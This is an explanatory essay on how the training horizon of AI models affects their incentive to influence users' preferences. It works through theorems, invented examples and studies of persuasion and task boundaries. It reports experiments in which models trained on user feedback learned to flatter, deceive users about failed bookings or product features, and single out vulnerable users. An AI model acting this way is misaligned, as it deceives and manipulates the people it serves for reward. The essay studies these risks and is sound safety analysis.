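At a given horizon, a particular kind of influence on the user's preferences is impossible, possible but not worth it to the assistant, or optimal, and this can change as the horizon grows. Once the influence is possible, a longer horizon can make it optimal if its late consequences add to the assistant's reward, or stop it from being optimal if they reduce that reward.

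### When a long enough horizon guarantees influence

Theorem 1 of the paper covers the case where the late consequences are gains. It concerns a person with two possible cognitive states, original ($\theta_0$) and changed ($\theta_1$), and it needs four further conditions:

- The model has finitely many states and actions.
- Transitions involve no chance.
- The person changes only if the assistant takes a particular action in a particular state that it can reach.
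- Once she has changed, she cannot change back.

The theorem compares long-run averages. Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step when the assistant follows policy $\pi$ forever, starting from state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$:

$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{\mathrm{RT}}(\text{first } h \text{ steps} \mid \pi, s, \theta)$$

Write $s_0$ for the starting state, $s'$ for the state immediately after the influencing action, and $\Pi_0$ for the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\varepsilon > 0$,

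$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_1) \;-\; \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) \;>\; \varepsilon$$

If the assistant can get more reward on average with the changed user than it ever could with the original one, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon, meaning that changing the user is optimal.

The proof constructs a policy that reaches the influencing action in as few steps as possible and then acts optimally with the changed user. Those first steps may lower reward, but their number is fixed, so they don't affect the average over an infinite future. In the long run, the policy's lead in total reward therefore grows by at least $\varepsilon$ per step and eventually exceeds any initial loss. Because the model is finite, there is a single horizon beyond which the policy outperforms every policy in $\Pi_0$.

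A one-off penalty for influencing users would only delay the point at which influence becomes worthwhile. If the penalty is 10,000 points and the influence gains 1 point per step, the gain exceeds the penalty after 10,000 steps. Ending the horizon before then removes the incentive, and so would a penalty that continued for as long as the user's preferences stayed changed.

The theorem requires the change in preferences to be permanent, which is a demanding condition. Bob's case falls outside it because he reverts whenever the system does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply with a gap of $100 - 10 = 90$ per step. Real people fall somewhere between these two cases. The director's taste may drift, for example, but her trustees' complaints could pull it back. The theorem also gives no figure for "sufficiently large", and the incentive describes only what the best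 policies do, which training may never find. Carroll and colleagues note that whether current recommender systems discover harmful long-term influence is still an open empirical question.

### An incentive that appears and then disappears

If the gains from influence fade, a longer horizon can first create the incentive and then remove it. An appendix to the paper contains a set of small constructed examples, of which the eighth shows the full sequence. The assistant chooses at the start between influence and inaction and must repeat that choice at every step. Inaction earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, because the person has not yet changed. From then on it earns $11 - s$, where $s$ is the number of steps already taken, so the rewards run 9, 8, 7 and downwards. (The appendix's summary table prints $10 - s$, but its worked sums use $11 - s$.)

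At a horizon of one, the assistant cannot change the person at all. At two it can, for a total of −20 against 2 for inaction. The later totals are:

| Horizon | Inaction | Influence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −20 + (9 + 8 + 7) = 4 | Inaction |
| 6 | 6 | −20 + (9 + 8 + 7 + 6) = 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | −20 + (9 + 8 + … − 3) = 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | −20 + (9 + 8 + … − 4) = 15 | Inaction |

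For any horizon $H$ of two or more, influence earns a total reward of $-\tfrac{1}{2}H^2 + \tfrac{23}{2}H - 41$. This is more than inaction earns at every horizon from 6 to 15, by as much as 14 points at horizons of 10 and 11, and less at every horizon from 16 onwards. Theorem 1 does not apply because the reward keeps falling and influence has no lasting average advantage.

A developer who found this behaviour at a horizon of ten could remove it by shortening the horizon to five or lengthening it to sixteen. Shortening the horizon from sixteen to ten as a precaution would create the problem. Whether a longer or shorter horizon increases influence therefore depends on when the costs and gains arrive.

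The incentive can switch with every extra step. In another of the appendix's constructions, influence earns 1 at each step. Avoiding it earns a small amount at first, say 0.5, and then alternates between 2 and 0. The running totals are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for influence, and 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5 for avoiding it. Influence therefore earns more at every odd horizon and less at every even one. Both options have a long-run average of 1, so the theorem again doesn't apply.

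Carroll and colleagues call this last example contrived, and nobody expects a chat assistant to face rewards like these. The examples show only that such reversals can occur. A more realistic difficulty is that users are open to several kinds of influence at once, each with its own crossing points. For example, lengthening a recommender's horizon to discourage clickbait might give it time to gain reward by forming addictive habits in users. A developer choosing a boundary has to consider every kind of influence the assistant could discover, and end the horizon before the first of them becomes worthwhile.

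### A clarifying question and a change of taste

An example with invented numbers can illustrate what the proposal to end the horizon with the task or session requires. Suppose the charity director completes one task per session, and rewards are measured relative to an assistant that drafts immediately and doesn't try to change her preferences. Asking a clarifying question lowers reward by 1 at first, because she would rather see a draft, but raises it by 4 later in the same task, because the draft needs fewer corrections. The assistant can also steer her towards the kind of report it writes easily. This preference shaping lowers reward by 1 in the first session, starting with the first reply, because she resists the unfamiliar style, then raises it by 0.5 in each later session, because she is easier to please.

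Over $n$ complete sessions, shaping earns $-1 + 0.5(n-1)$.

| Training horizon | Clarifying question | Preference shaping |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | −1 | −1 |
| One task (one session) | +3 | −1 |
| Two sessions | +3 | −0.5 |
| Three sessions | +3 | 0 |
| Four sessions | +3 | +0.5 |
| Ten sessions | +3 | +3.5 |

Training with a one-turn horizon rewards neither asking the question nor shaping the user's taste. A one-task horizon rewards only asking. With a three-session horizon, shaping her taste leaves total reward unchanged, so some reward-maximising policies don't shape it and there is no influence incentive by the definition above. Shaping increases total reward once the horizon reaches four sessions. Because the assistant can do both, the best policy from then on asks the question and also shapes her taste, even if asking scores higher.

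The cut works here because of an assumption about timing. Let $C(b)$ be the net reward from good collaboration up to a boundary $b$, and $P(b)$ the net reward from preference shaping up to the same point. The boundary encourages the first and discourages the second if

$$C(b) > 0 > P(b)$$

The horizon must therefore be long enough for good collaboration to gain more reward than it loses, but short enough that every available kind of preference shaping still loses more than it gains. Experiments with CollabLLM and similar methods support the first condition for short tasks but provide no evidence about the second.

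Ending the horizon at the session discourages shaping largely because shaping lowers reward at first. If steering the director had no such effect, its net reward at the end of the first session would be 0, and training would neither encourage nor discourage it. The assistant might then pick up the habit by accident, with no penalty to remove it. If her resistance lowered reward by only 0.2 and the new style avoided 0.3 worth of corrections in that same session, shaping would gain a net 0.1 before the session ended, and ending the horizon there would fail to discourage it.

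Whether shaping is worth it also depends on how long her new taste lasts. If the effect halves with each session, the later gains are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. They add up to less than 1 however many sessions follow, so they never make up for the loss from shaping her taste. If the effect lasts, the safe number of sessions in this example is the same for every user, but the safe length of time depends on how often they return. A daily user reaches the fourth session within a week, while someone who returns once a month takes about three months.

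A discount factor can impose the same separation gradually. Suppose each session has 20 turns and the gains from shaping arrive every 20 turns. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, a reward one session away keeps 82% of its value, and a lasting change of taste is worth about +1.2 over an unlimited future. With 0.95, the reward keeps only 36% of its value, and the change is worth about −0.7. At this steeper discount, a question that returns 4 points ten turns later still earns about +1.4, but if the points arrive 28 turns later, they no longer make up for the reward lost by asking. A discount steep enough to suppress shaping therefore also penalises slow collaboration, whereas a boundary at the end of the task gives full credit to everything before it.

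Neither device deals with influence that raises reward early and lowers it later. Suppose a reassuring answer gains 1 point within the task and loses 2 in later sessions, once the director discovers that it was wrong. A horizon that includes those sessions gives the answer −1. A horizon that ends with the task gives it +1, because it excludes the later losses as well as the later gains from shaping.

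## Can influencing the user pay off within one conversation?

Ending the horizon at the end of the task or session discourages preference shaping only if the reward for influencing the user arrives after that point. For some kinds of influence, it arrives almost at once. In experiments published since 2024, models learned to flatter and deceive simulated users within one or two turns, and 15 minutes of text chat shifted real people's political opinions by more than ten points out of a hundred. Most of that shift had disappeared when researchers asked again months later, so the assumption that the reward arrives late looks more plausible for lasting changes than for influence in general.

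### A better rating or a changed preference

Suppose the charity director rates the assistant at the end of Monday's session. The assistant can raise her rating without improving the report. It can praise her outline, which puts her in a good mood, or falsely claim to have checked her figures against last year's accounts. Neither changes what she wants. She still wants accurate figures, and she will be angry if she finds out that nobody checked them.

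The assistant could also persuade her that the trustees don't need a cash-flow table, so that she approves of a report without one. That change might last only until she next talks to her treasurer. Her preferences would have changed in a lasting way if she came to prefer reports without awkward tables in general.

The model by Carroll and colleagues counts all of these as changes in the user's cognitive state, but the horizon argument also has to separate them by when the reward arrives. It applies to lasting changes of preference, because these keep raising the reward in later sessions and may need those sessions to make up for any reward lost in producing them. Praise and false assurances are rewarded in the rating at the end of the same chat. A horizon long enough to include the benefit of a clarifying question will usually include that rating too.

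### Training on a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a model learns when its reward is the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of a paid rater's judgement (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users and give the feedback. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make well-received replies more likely and badly received ones less likely, then used the updated model for the next round.

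The conversations were very short:

| Setting | Turns | What tended to earn good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | 2 | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
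| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

In most of these cases, the assistant is gaming the user's momentary judgement. The traveller who is told her booking went through still wants a ticket, and she gives a thumbs-up because she can't see the error. The advice setting is closer to preference shaping, since the user arrives undecided about smoking and may leave having chosen to try it, and the reward follows in the same conversation. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic because they built it so that users who took the harmful step had a good experience.

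In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users, rather than all of them, would give good feedback to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

Two attempts to correct the training had limited success. Adding conventional safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of it, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was harder for the second model to detect as harmful.

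Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. This is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe, because training at those lengths was unstable and they concluded that their method did not handle it well enough. The experiments show that models can learn fast influence, but not whether they can learn slow influence.

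All the users were simulated, and the models are small by current standards. But Williams and colleagues cite some support from real people, a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which ordinary RLHF taught models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

Two months later, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar pattern in chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. Each simulated customer could pick one of three options or none, and had to ask the chatbot about their features. Liang and colleagues could therefore compare the customer's satisfaction with a measure of what she actually got:

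$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if she chooses nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if her choice fails her requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest suitable price}}{\text{price she paid}} & \text{if her choice meets it} \end{cases}$$

A customer who pays £500 when a suitable product was available for £400 gets a utility of 0.8. When the reward was a rating given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. In the shopping task, utility ended up below zero, which means customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two products had the 8K resolution she required, but neither did.

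### When the reward includes a sale

For a sales agent, getting the customer to want something is the task itself. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, trained such an agent with simulated customers, drawing on 31,000 real sales dialogues. Most of the team works at Meituan, a Chinese technology company. The reward at the end of each session was

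$$R_{\text{session}} = \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{sale}] \;-\; \beta \cdot V$$

The first term is $\alpha$ if a language model judges that the customer intends to buy, and 0 otherwise. $V$ is a penalty for breaking rules, such as those against false promises, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two terms. Smaller rewards for each turn discouraged repetition, replies of the wrong length and copying from standard scripts. Yang and colleagues scaled the two kinds of reward separately so that the large but infrequent reward for a sale did not overwhelm the smaller ones. They also passed the session reward back to every turn without a discount, so an opening remark could get as much credit as the closing pitch.

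The resulting agent made a sale in 24.44% of its test conversations, compared with 22.23% for the model it was trained from and 21.64% for a version trained only on single turns. The single-turn version also repeated itself far more from one turn to the next (41.75% against 2.71%) and scored lower on following the rules (60.09 against 66.72). Extending the horizon from the turn to the session therefore made the agent both more pleasant to talk to and better at selling.

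Ending the horizon at the session does not discourage persuasion here, because the sale happens before the session ends. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the method could be used to manipulate customers' preferences, and offer the rule-breaking penalty as a safeguard. But the penalty applies to forbidden phrases and false promises, so a pitch with neither could still lead someone to buy a service she has no use for.

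The sales figure includes customers who learn about a useful service and buy it, so it doesn't show how much manipulation took place. The customers were also simulated. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real sales rates across 50 combinations of product and customer type. This suggests that the simulator predicts which products sell to which customers, but it doesn't establish that an agent trained to persuade the simulator will be equally good at persuading people. If the developer of a general assistant starts to reward purchases or subscription upgrades made during a chat, the assistant can earn that reward within the session by influencing the user.

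### How far one conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in real people over four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

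Compared with the control group, the AI models moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Elite competitive debaters, who had been paid to research the topics in advance, moved it by 8.3 points in the first experiment. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal they discussed with an AI model, 48% ended up supporting it.

In these experiments, the models were instructed to persuade but were not trained with a reward for doing so. The results therefore indicate how much influence is possible in one conversation, but they don't show that an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction would learn to exert it.

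One finding does suggest how an assistant might learn to influence users by accident. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, since false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI models to human message lengths and typing speeds, the number of claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The models then moved opinion by 4.2 points less, and participants' ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. An assistant rewarded for such ratings might learn to make many claims because users like them, and change users' opinions as a side effect. It would receive the whole reward for making those claims within the conversation.

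In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals a second time, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, the researchers had asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and a conversation with an AI model had raised donations by 21 pence on average. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

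This is fairly good news for the proposal. If a single conversation has a large effect at first and a small one by the following year, a lasting change probably requires repeated conversations, and a boundary at the end of the first would exclude most of the reward for it. But users usually return much sooner than ten months later, and two measurements can't show how quickly the effect faded in between. If it declined at a constant rate over the median gap of ten months, it halved about every 3.6 months, and a user who returned after a week would retain about 96% of it. If most of it disappeared overnight, that user would retain very little. Under the slower decline, influence in one session could keep earning reward over many later ones, and a session boundary would exclude much more reward.

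Political opinions may also be a poor guide to other preferences. People hear about immigration or taxes from many sources, which can pull their views back towards where they started. The charity director may see few annual reports besides her own, so a new taste in layout could last longer.

### Clickbait at the last step

A small example by Carroll and colleagues resembles the reassuring answer that gains a point now and loses two later. At each step, a recommender system shows a reader either news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward at first but leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, and her later ratings are lower.

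An example with invented scores that follow this pattern shows what the best policy does. A trusting reader rates news 3 and clickbait 5. After seeing clickbait, she becomes permanently disillusioned and rates news 1 and clickbait 0.

| Episode length | News throughout | News, then clickbait at the last step | Clickbait first, then news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
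| 4 | 12 | 14 | 8 |

For any episode length, the best policy is to show news until the last step and then show clickbait. Carroll and colleagues list the same policy as optimal for real-time reward in their version. The recommender shows news as long as the reader's disappointment can still reduce its total reward. Showing clickbait at the last step gains 2 points because her disappointment comes after the episode ends.

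With a moving window of two steps or more, the recommender always shows news, because it replans before it reaches the clickbait at the end of each plan. But for an assistant, such a window would also include the later sessions in which shaping the user's preferences increases reward.

The assistant's closing reply to the director on Friday is like that last piece of clickbait, because an error the assistant conceals there will be discovered too late to affect the reward.

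The problem isn't confined to the last reply, because the important moment is when the user finds out. Suppose a misleading reply gains $g$ immediately and costs $\ell$ if she discovers the truth before the boundary, which happens with probability $p$. Misleading her increases expected reward when

$$g > p\,\ell$$

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 5, misleading the user pays off whenever the chance of discovery is below one in five. In the booking experiment that chance was close to zero, since a traveller whose ticket did not exist might not find out until she reached the airport. A mistake in Monday's first reply can also go unpenalised if it is discovered after the horizon ends. This favours ending the horizon with the task instead of the session when the task is longer. If Wednesday's accounts expose a false claim the assistant made on Monday, a task-length reward can include the damage.

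Making the end unpredictable would help somewhat. In the clickbait example, if every step has the same chance of being the last, showing clickbait to a trusting reader is worthwhile only when that chance is above one half. But the end of a task is often easy to recognise, for instance when the user asks for a final version. The assistant can also cause the episode to end. If a simulated user leaves once satisfied, and the reward is her satisfaction, a convincing claim that the work is complete will raise the reward and end the episode before she checks the work.

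### Waiting for the consequences

A longer horizon is the obvious remedy for influence that raises reward at first but lowers it later. Carroll and colleagues, citing Chen's 2019 talk, report that YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommender system partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test succeeded. A longer horizon could also reward addictive habits, though, so success against clickbait doesn't settle whether the change was better overall.

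Liang and colleagues tried to include the later consequences without waiting for them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, begins with the same conversation between a customer and a chatbot. The simulated customer then makes a decision, and a language model acting as a "world model" simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets her requirement. An evaluator judges the chatbot's advice only after seeing the outcome.

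The theory behind this compares two ways of estimating what a conversation was worth. Let $s$ be the state of the world after the conversation and $EU(s)$ the utility the user can expect from there, given how she is likely to act. An immediate rating depends on what she believes about the world, $b^H$, while hindsight depends on the world model's estimate, $P^W$:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}\left[EU(s)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s)\right]$$

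The chatbot can raise the first value by making the user too optimistic, because $b^H$ depends on what it told her. It can't raise the second that way, because the world model doesn't take the conversation as input. The world model may still be wrong, but its errors don't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't exploit them by making false ones. It can still increase its reward by helping the user make a better decision.

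For each of the three advice tasks, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which served as both evaluator and world model. In the shopping task, utility and satisfaction rose together during hindsight training, and utility ended above zero. The gap between the two was smallest when the evaluator had full rather than partial information about the outcome. People in an online study also made better choices with the hindsight-trained chatbot and were more satisfied with it. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, a model trained with hindsight on shopping conversations alone did better than one trained on immediate ratings.

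These results support extending the horizon past the end of the conversation, but not necessarily to the whole relationship with the user. The simulated future contains the outcome of one purchase, which arguably belongs to the same task as the advice. It contains no later shopping trip on which the customer would be easier to please because their tastes had changed, so it penalizes deception without rewarding slow preference shaping.

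However, the method can still reward a chatbot for changing what the user wants. Its theory assumes that her preferences are fixed, and hindsight corrects only her expectations about what will happen. If the chatbot persuaded a customer that she had never needed 8K resolution, she might be content with the product even after seeing how it performed, and an evaluator who shared her new view would reward the chatbot for persuading her. Judging the outcome by her original requirement would avoid this, but would also penalise a chatbot that had given her a good reason to change her mind.

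### Does the proposal survive?

Defenders of the proposal can reply that the boundary was only meant to remove slow influence, and that removing fast influence requires a better reward. This is a good answer for flattery that the user never sees through. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a kind of influence is already optimal at a horizon of one step, shortening the horizon can't remove it. A longer horizon doesn't help either if the flattery never lowers later rewards. Such cases are therefore no reason to prefer a different boundary.

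This argument is weaker when the user eventually finds out. A horizon that included the following month could keep the model from gaining reward through a false booking confirmation or a concealed error, and ending it earlier gives up that protection. The proposal then accepts more deception of this kind in exchange for less slow preference shaping, and relies on a better reward to offset the added deception. Hindsight simulation provided such a reward in a shop where a table listed every product's features. An annual report has no such table, and an imperfect check can leave other tactics open. When the lie was blocked in the booking experiment, the model found a subtler way to avoid bad feedback.

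Influence that is rewarded within one task can also change the user over time. An assistant that learns to flatter because flattery raises the rating within a task will flatter the director in every task. After a year she may expect praise and have little patience with criticism, even though no reward ever depended on how she changed. Ending the horizon at the task removes the reward for changing her in order to benefit later, but it doesn't penalise lasting changes that are by-products of habits rewarded within each task.

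The proposal survives only as a narrower claim about lasting changes that benefit the assistant mostly in later sessions. It also depends on a reward that doesn't increase with sales or agreement and that takes account of whether the work turned out well. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, opinion changes faded, which fits this claim, but that study concerned politics and involved no training. Williams and colleagues' longest horizon was ten steps, and the training was unstable. Neither they nor the Liang and Yang teams trained an assistant across several sessions with the same user, so their experiments can't show whether slow preference shaping would emerge in such training and disappear when the horizon ends earlier.

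## Do real tasks end when a session ends?

The proposal allows the horizon to end with either the task or the session. In most experiments so far, this choice hardly mattered because each simulated user had a single goal. But logs of real users' web searches and work with assistants contain sessions with several tasks, and tasks that continue over several sessions. Sessions are fairly easy to find in a log, but they often end at the wrong point for the proposal. Ending the horizon with the task would be better, but tasks are much harder to find.

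### How tasks and sessions overlap

| Relation | Example | Effect of ending the horizon with the session |
|---|---|---|
| One task in one session | The charity director writes a thank-you letter and closes the chat | Same as ending it with the task |
| Several tasks in one session | She writes a letter, a speech and a leaflet in one sitting | The reward for work on the letter also includes the speech and the leaflet |
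| One task over several sessions | She writes the annual report on Monday, Wednesday and Friday | The reward for Monday's work excludes the finished report |
| An activity with no end | She practises Spanish every week | The horizon ends each time, but no task does |

A session with several tasks can make preference shaping worthwhile before the session ends. In the earlier invented example, which assumed one task per session, steering the director's taste in reports produced a net gain in reward from the fourth session onwards. If she writes four similar reports in one session, the gain comes within that session. Unrelated tasks add less to it, because a taste for a certain kind of report doesn't make her easier to please when she asks about train times.

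### Evidence from web search

Researchers first studied this problem in web search, where a new session usually starts after 30 minutes without activity. Jones and Klinkner (2008), in *Beyond the Session Timeout*, tested whether such cuts match what people are trying to do. Annotators read three days of Yahoo searches by 312 people (8,226 queries) and grouped them by purpose. Jones and Klinkner called a single information need a goal and a set of related goals a mission. For example, looking up a nature reserve and its distance was a goal within the mission of finding somewhere to hike around San Francisco.

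Most goals (63%) lasted under a minute, but 15% contained a gap of at least 30 minutes, so the standard timeout would split them. Also, 17% of missions overlapped with others or resumed after an interruption. One searcher moved to a new goal after three seconds, although several minutes often passed between queries on the same goal.

The 30-minute rule was correct about whether the goal had changed for 66.5% of pairs of consecutive queries, compared with 54.2% for assuming that it never changed. When Jones and Klinkner removed queries that only repeated the previous one, the rule's accuracy fell to 57.2%, below the 63.1% for assuming that the goal changed every time. A model that also used the queries' wording, their search results and patterns in other users' searches was 93.0% accurate with the repeats included.

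How often tasks cross sessions depends heavily on which tasks one counts. In *Modeling and Analysis of Cross-Session Search Tasks* (2011), Kotov, Bennett and colleagues followed 10,852 active Bing users who had started a task of at least two different queries in the first two days of a week. Only 15.6% returned to it later that week. The true figure is probably higher, because the automatic method recognised a task mainly by shared words. In a smaller sample, human annotators found roughly twice as many queries belonging to these tasks.

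Wang, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to Extract Cross-Session Search Tasks*, asked annotators to sort five days of searches by 1,436 Bing users into tasks. Of the 10,327 tasks they found, 12.7% crossed a session boundary. Most tasks had only one query, but of those with two or more, 57.2% crossed a boundary. These multi-query tasks took 2.8 sessions on average and lasted just over eight hours from first query to last. The sample excluded users with only one session, which pushes these figures up.

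When choosing the horizon, the share of work matters more than the share of tasks. Ending it at the session would be right for the great majority of tasks, but if the tasks that crossed sessions were about as long as the other tasks with several queries, it would be wrong for roughly 37% of all the queries in that sample.

These percentages may not carry over to assistants. An assistant can do in one reply what once took ten searches, so more tasks fit within a session. But people also give assistants larger jobs than they gave search engines.

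### Conversations with assistants and coding agents

In recent logs, one chat often contains several tasks. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analyses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people in the United States, with more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. Because people pursued unrelated topics in the same chat, the researchers split chats of more than ten prompts wherever consecutive prompts stopped sharing words. This produced about 395,000 conversations, averaging around three prompts each. The researchers left shorter chats whole, so some conversations probably still mix topics.

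The interface also affects what a thread contains. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) studied teachers in Sierra Leone who used an assistant through WhatsApp, which had no button for starting a new chat, so each teacher's messages stayed in one ongoing thread. A language model grouped the messages into conversations by common goal. It found that 66% of queries began a new conversation, so the average conversation was about one and a half queries long.

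In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) examined 4,782 coding-agent sessions in JetBrains tools. Of these, 50.9% contained a single user message and 33% contained three or more. In the 16,000 agent sessions analysed in *PersonaForge* (2026), half of them from one company's internal assistant, the median was 10 user turns. The typical session length in one product is therefore a poor basis for setting the horizon in another.

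Slinko and colleagues also found that programmers switch between kinds of request within a session. Someone who begins by asking for a new feature may then ask how the existing code works, and later ask for a plan and a review. These requests can all serve one goal, so a new kind of request need not mean a new task. Changes of goal seem less common. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers and classified the users by behaviour. Users who redirected their goals midway accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others.

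There is less data on how often people resume tasks. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a platform that gave each user a single thread. Its 9,586 users averaged 1.72 sessions each during the study, and a session lasted about seven minutes. Some users therefore came back, but the average doesn't show whether they returned to the same task.

### Long-running agents

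Agents can now take on jobs that would occupy a person for a day or more. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Baumann and colleagues cite METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

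The 12 hours are the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the time the agent takes or the time a user spends with it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. A fast agent may finish in one session what would have taken its user a week of evenings, so a long time horizon doesn't show that tasks outlast sessions.

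Better evidence comes from developers' accounts of large projects. *Codified Context* (2026) documents work on one codebase over 70 days and 283 sessions, with 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 autonomous agent turns. Only about 13% of the sessions followed a set sequence of planning, execution and review. The rest went straight to building or debugging, so they had no formal point at which a task began or ended.

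Those 70 days were one task or hundreds, depending on how broadly one defines a goal. In Jones and Klinkner's terms, fixing one bug is a goal and building the system is a mission. If the horizon ends with the bug fix, the reward leaves out the trouble that a careless fix causes three weeks later. If it ends when the system is finished, it spans hundreds of sessions with the same developer, which is more than enough time for a change in his standards to raise the reward.

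A long job can also fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. When this happens, the software typically condenses the work so far into notes and continues in a fresh window. A single request can pass through several windows without the user doing anything further.

### Activities that never finish

Some activities have no result that completes them. In the Yahoo study, for example, some people looked up baby names or favourite television stars every few hours for all three days. With assistants, the more important cases are coaching, companionship and continuing care, such as help with a chronic illness.

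Developers would have to impose a boundary on ongoing tasks such as coaching and companionship. Ending the horizon with each session rewards an AI running coach for how the conversation went, even if the client never runs. A milestone such as a first 10-kilometre race gives a real result to judge, but takes months to arrive. A fixed period, such as four weeks, is simple to apply, but it covers four sessions for one client and 28 for another. Companionship has no milestones, and often developers can score only how the user feels.

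The usual argument for an early boundary also applies less clearly here. A good running coach wants the client to enjoy running more next year than she does now, and that may be why she hired the coach.

### Ways to find the boundary

Training with simulated users largely avoids the problem, because the developer writes the task and knows when it is complete. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a test for coding assistants, ends a session when every subtask is settled, when the simulated user loses confidence and gives up, or when the number of turns reaches three times the number of subtasks. Training on real conversations requires a rule for identifying where a task ends.

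The simplest rule is to end the episode when the thread ends. This cuts a task short whenever the user continues it in a new chat, and it includes any unrelated tasks she does in the old one. On a platform with one thread per user, the episode includes every interaction she has with the assistant, so the rule removes none of the reward for shaping her preferences.

An inactivity timeout finds sessions well. *Identification of User Sessions with Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering* describes a variant that adapts to each user's bursts of activity and agreed with human judges on 98% of session boundaries. But a timeout splits every task that continues the next day, and it groups tasks done back to back into one session. When an agent is involved, the session's end also depends on whether the agent's activity counts or only the user's.

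Where a context window ends depends on the amount of text, which has little to do with anyone's goals. A long agent task spans several windows, while months of short companionship chats might fit into one.

Users could also declare their own projects. Users of early library search systems effectively did this by logging in for one task and logging out afterwards. The rule rarely cuts a task off too early unless users file its stages separately. But a project as broad as "Work" covers much more than one task. The rule also depends on effort that many users won't make, an objection Kotov and colleagues raise to an earlier tool that asked searchers to label their tasks.

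A verified result, such as code that passes its tests, is the most meaningful end point and the rarest. *SWE-Together* (2026) tried to turn real coding sessions into tasks with automatic checks, and only 109 of 11,260 sessions (0.97%) passed its deliberately strict filters. Accepting code into the project is a looser test, but in a quarter of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent wrote none of the code that users kept. Many of those users wanted an explanation or help with a bug. Waiting for verification leaves out little that affects the result, but it leaves most conversations with no end point. If the check comes months later, the episode also includes whatever happened in between.

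Developers can combine these signals with the content of the conversation. *Mind the Goal* (2025) uses a language model to mark each turn that starts a new goal. In the Sierra Leone study, a model compared each new message with the current conversation, and a gap of more than 48 hours always started a new one. This handles several tasks in a row, but it counts a task twice if the user leaves it and comes back. To rejoin the two parts, it would have to compare messages that are not next to each other. Jones and Klinkner did this for search queries and correctly judged whether two queries belonged to the same mission 88.8% of the time, compared with 67.5% for always assuming that they did not.

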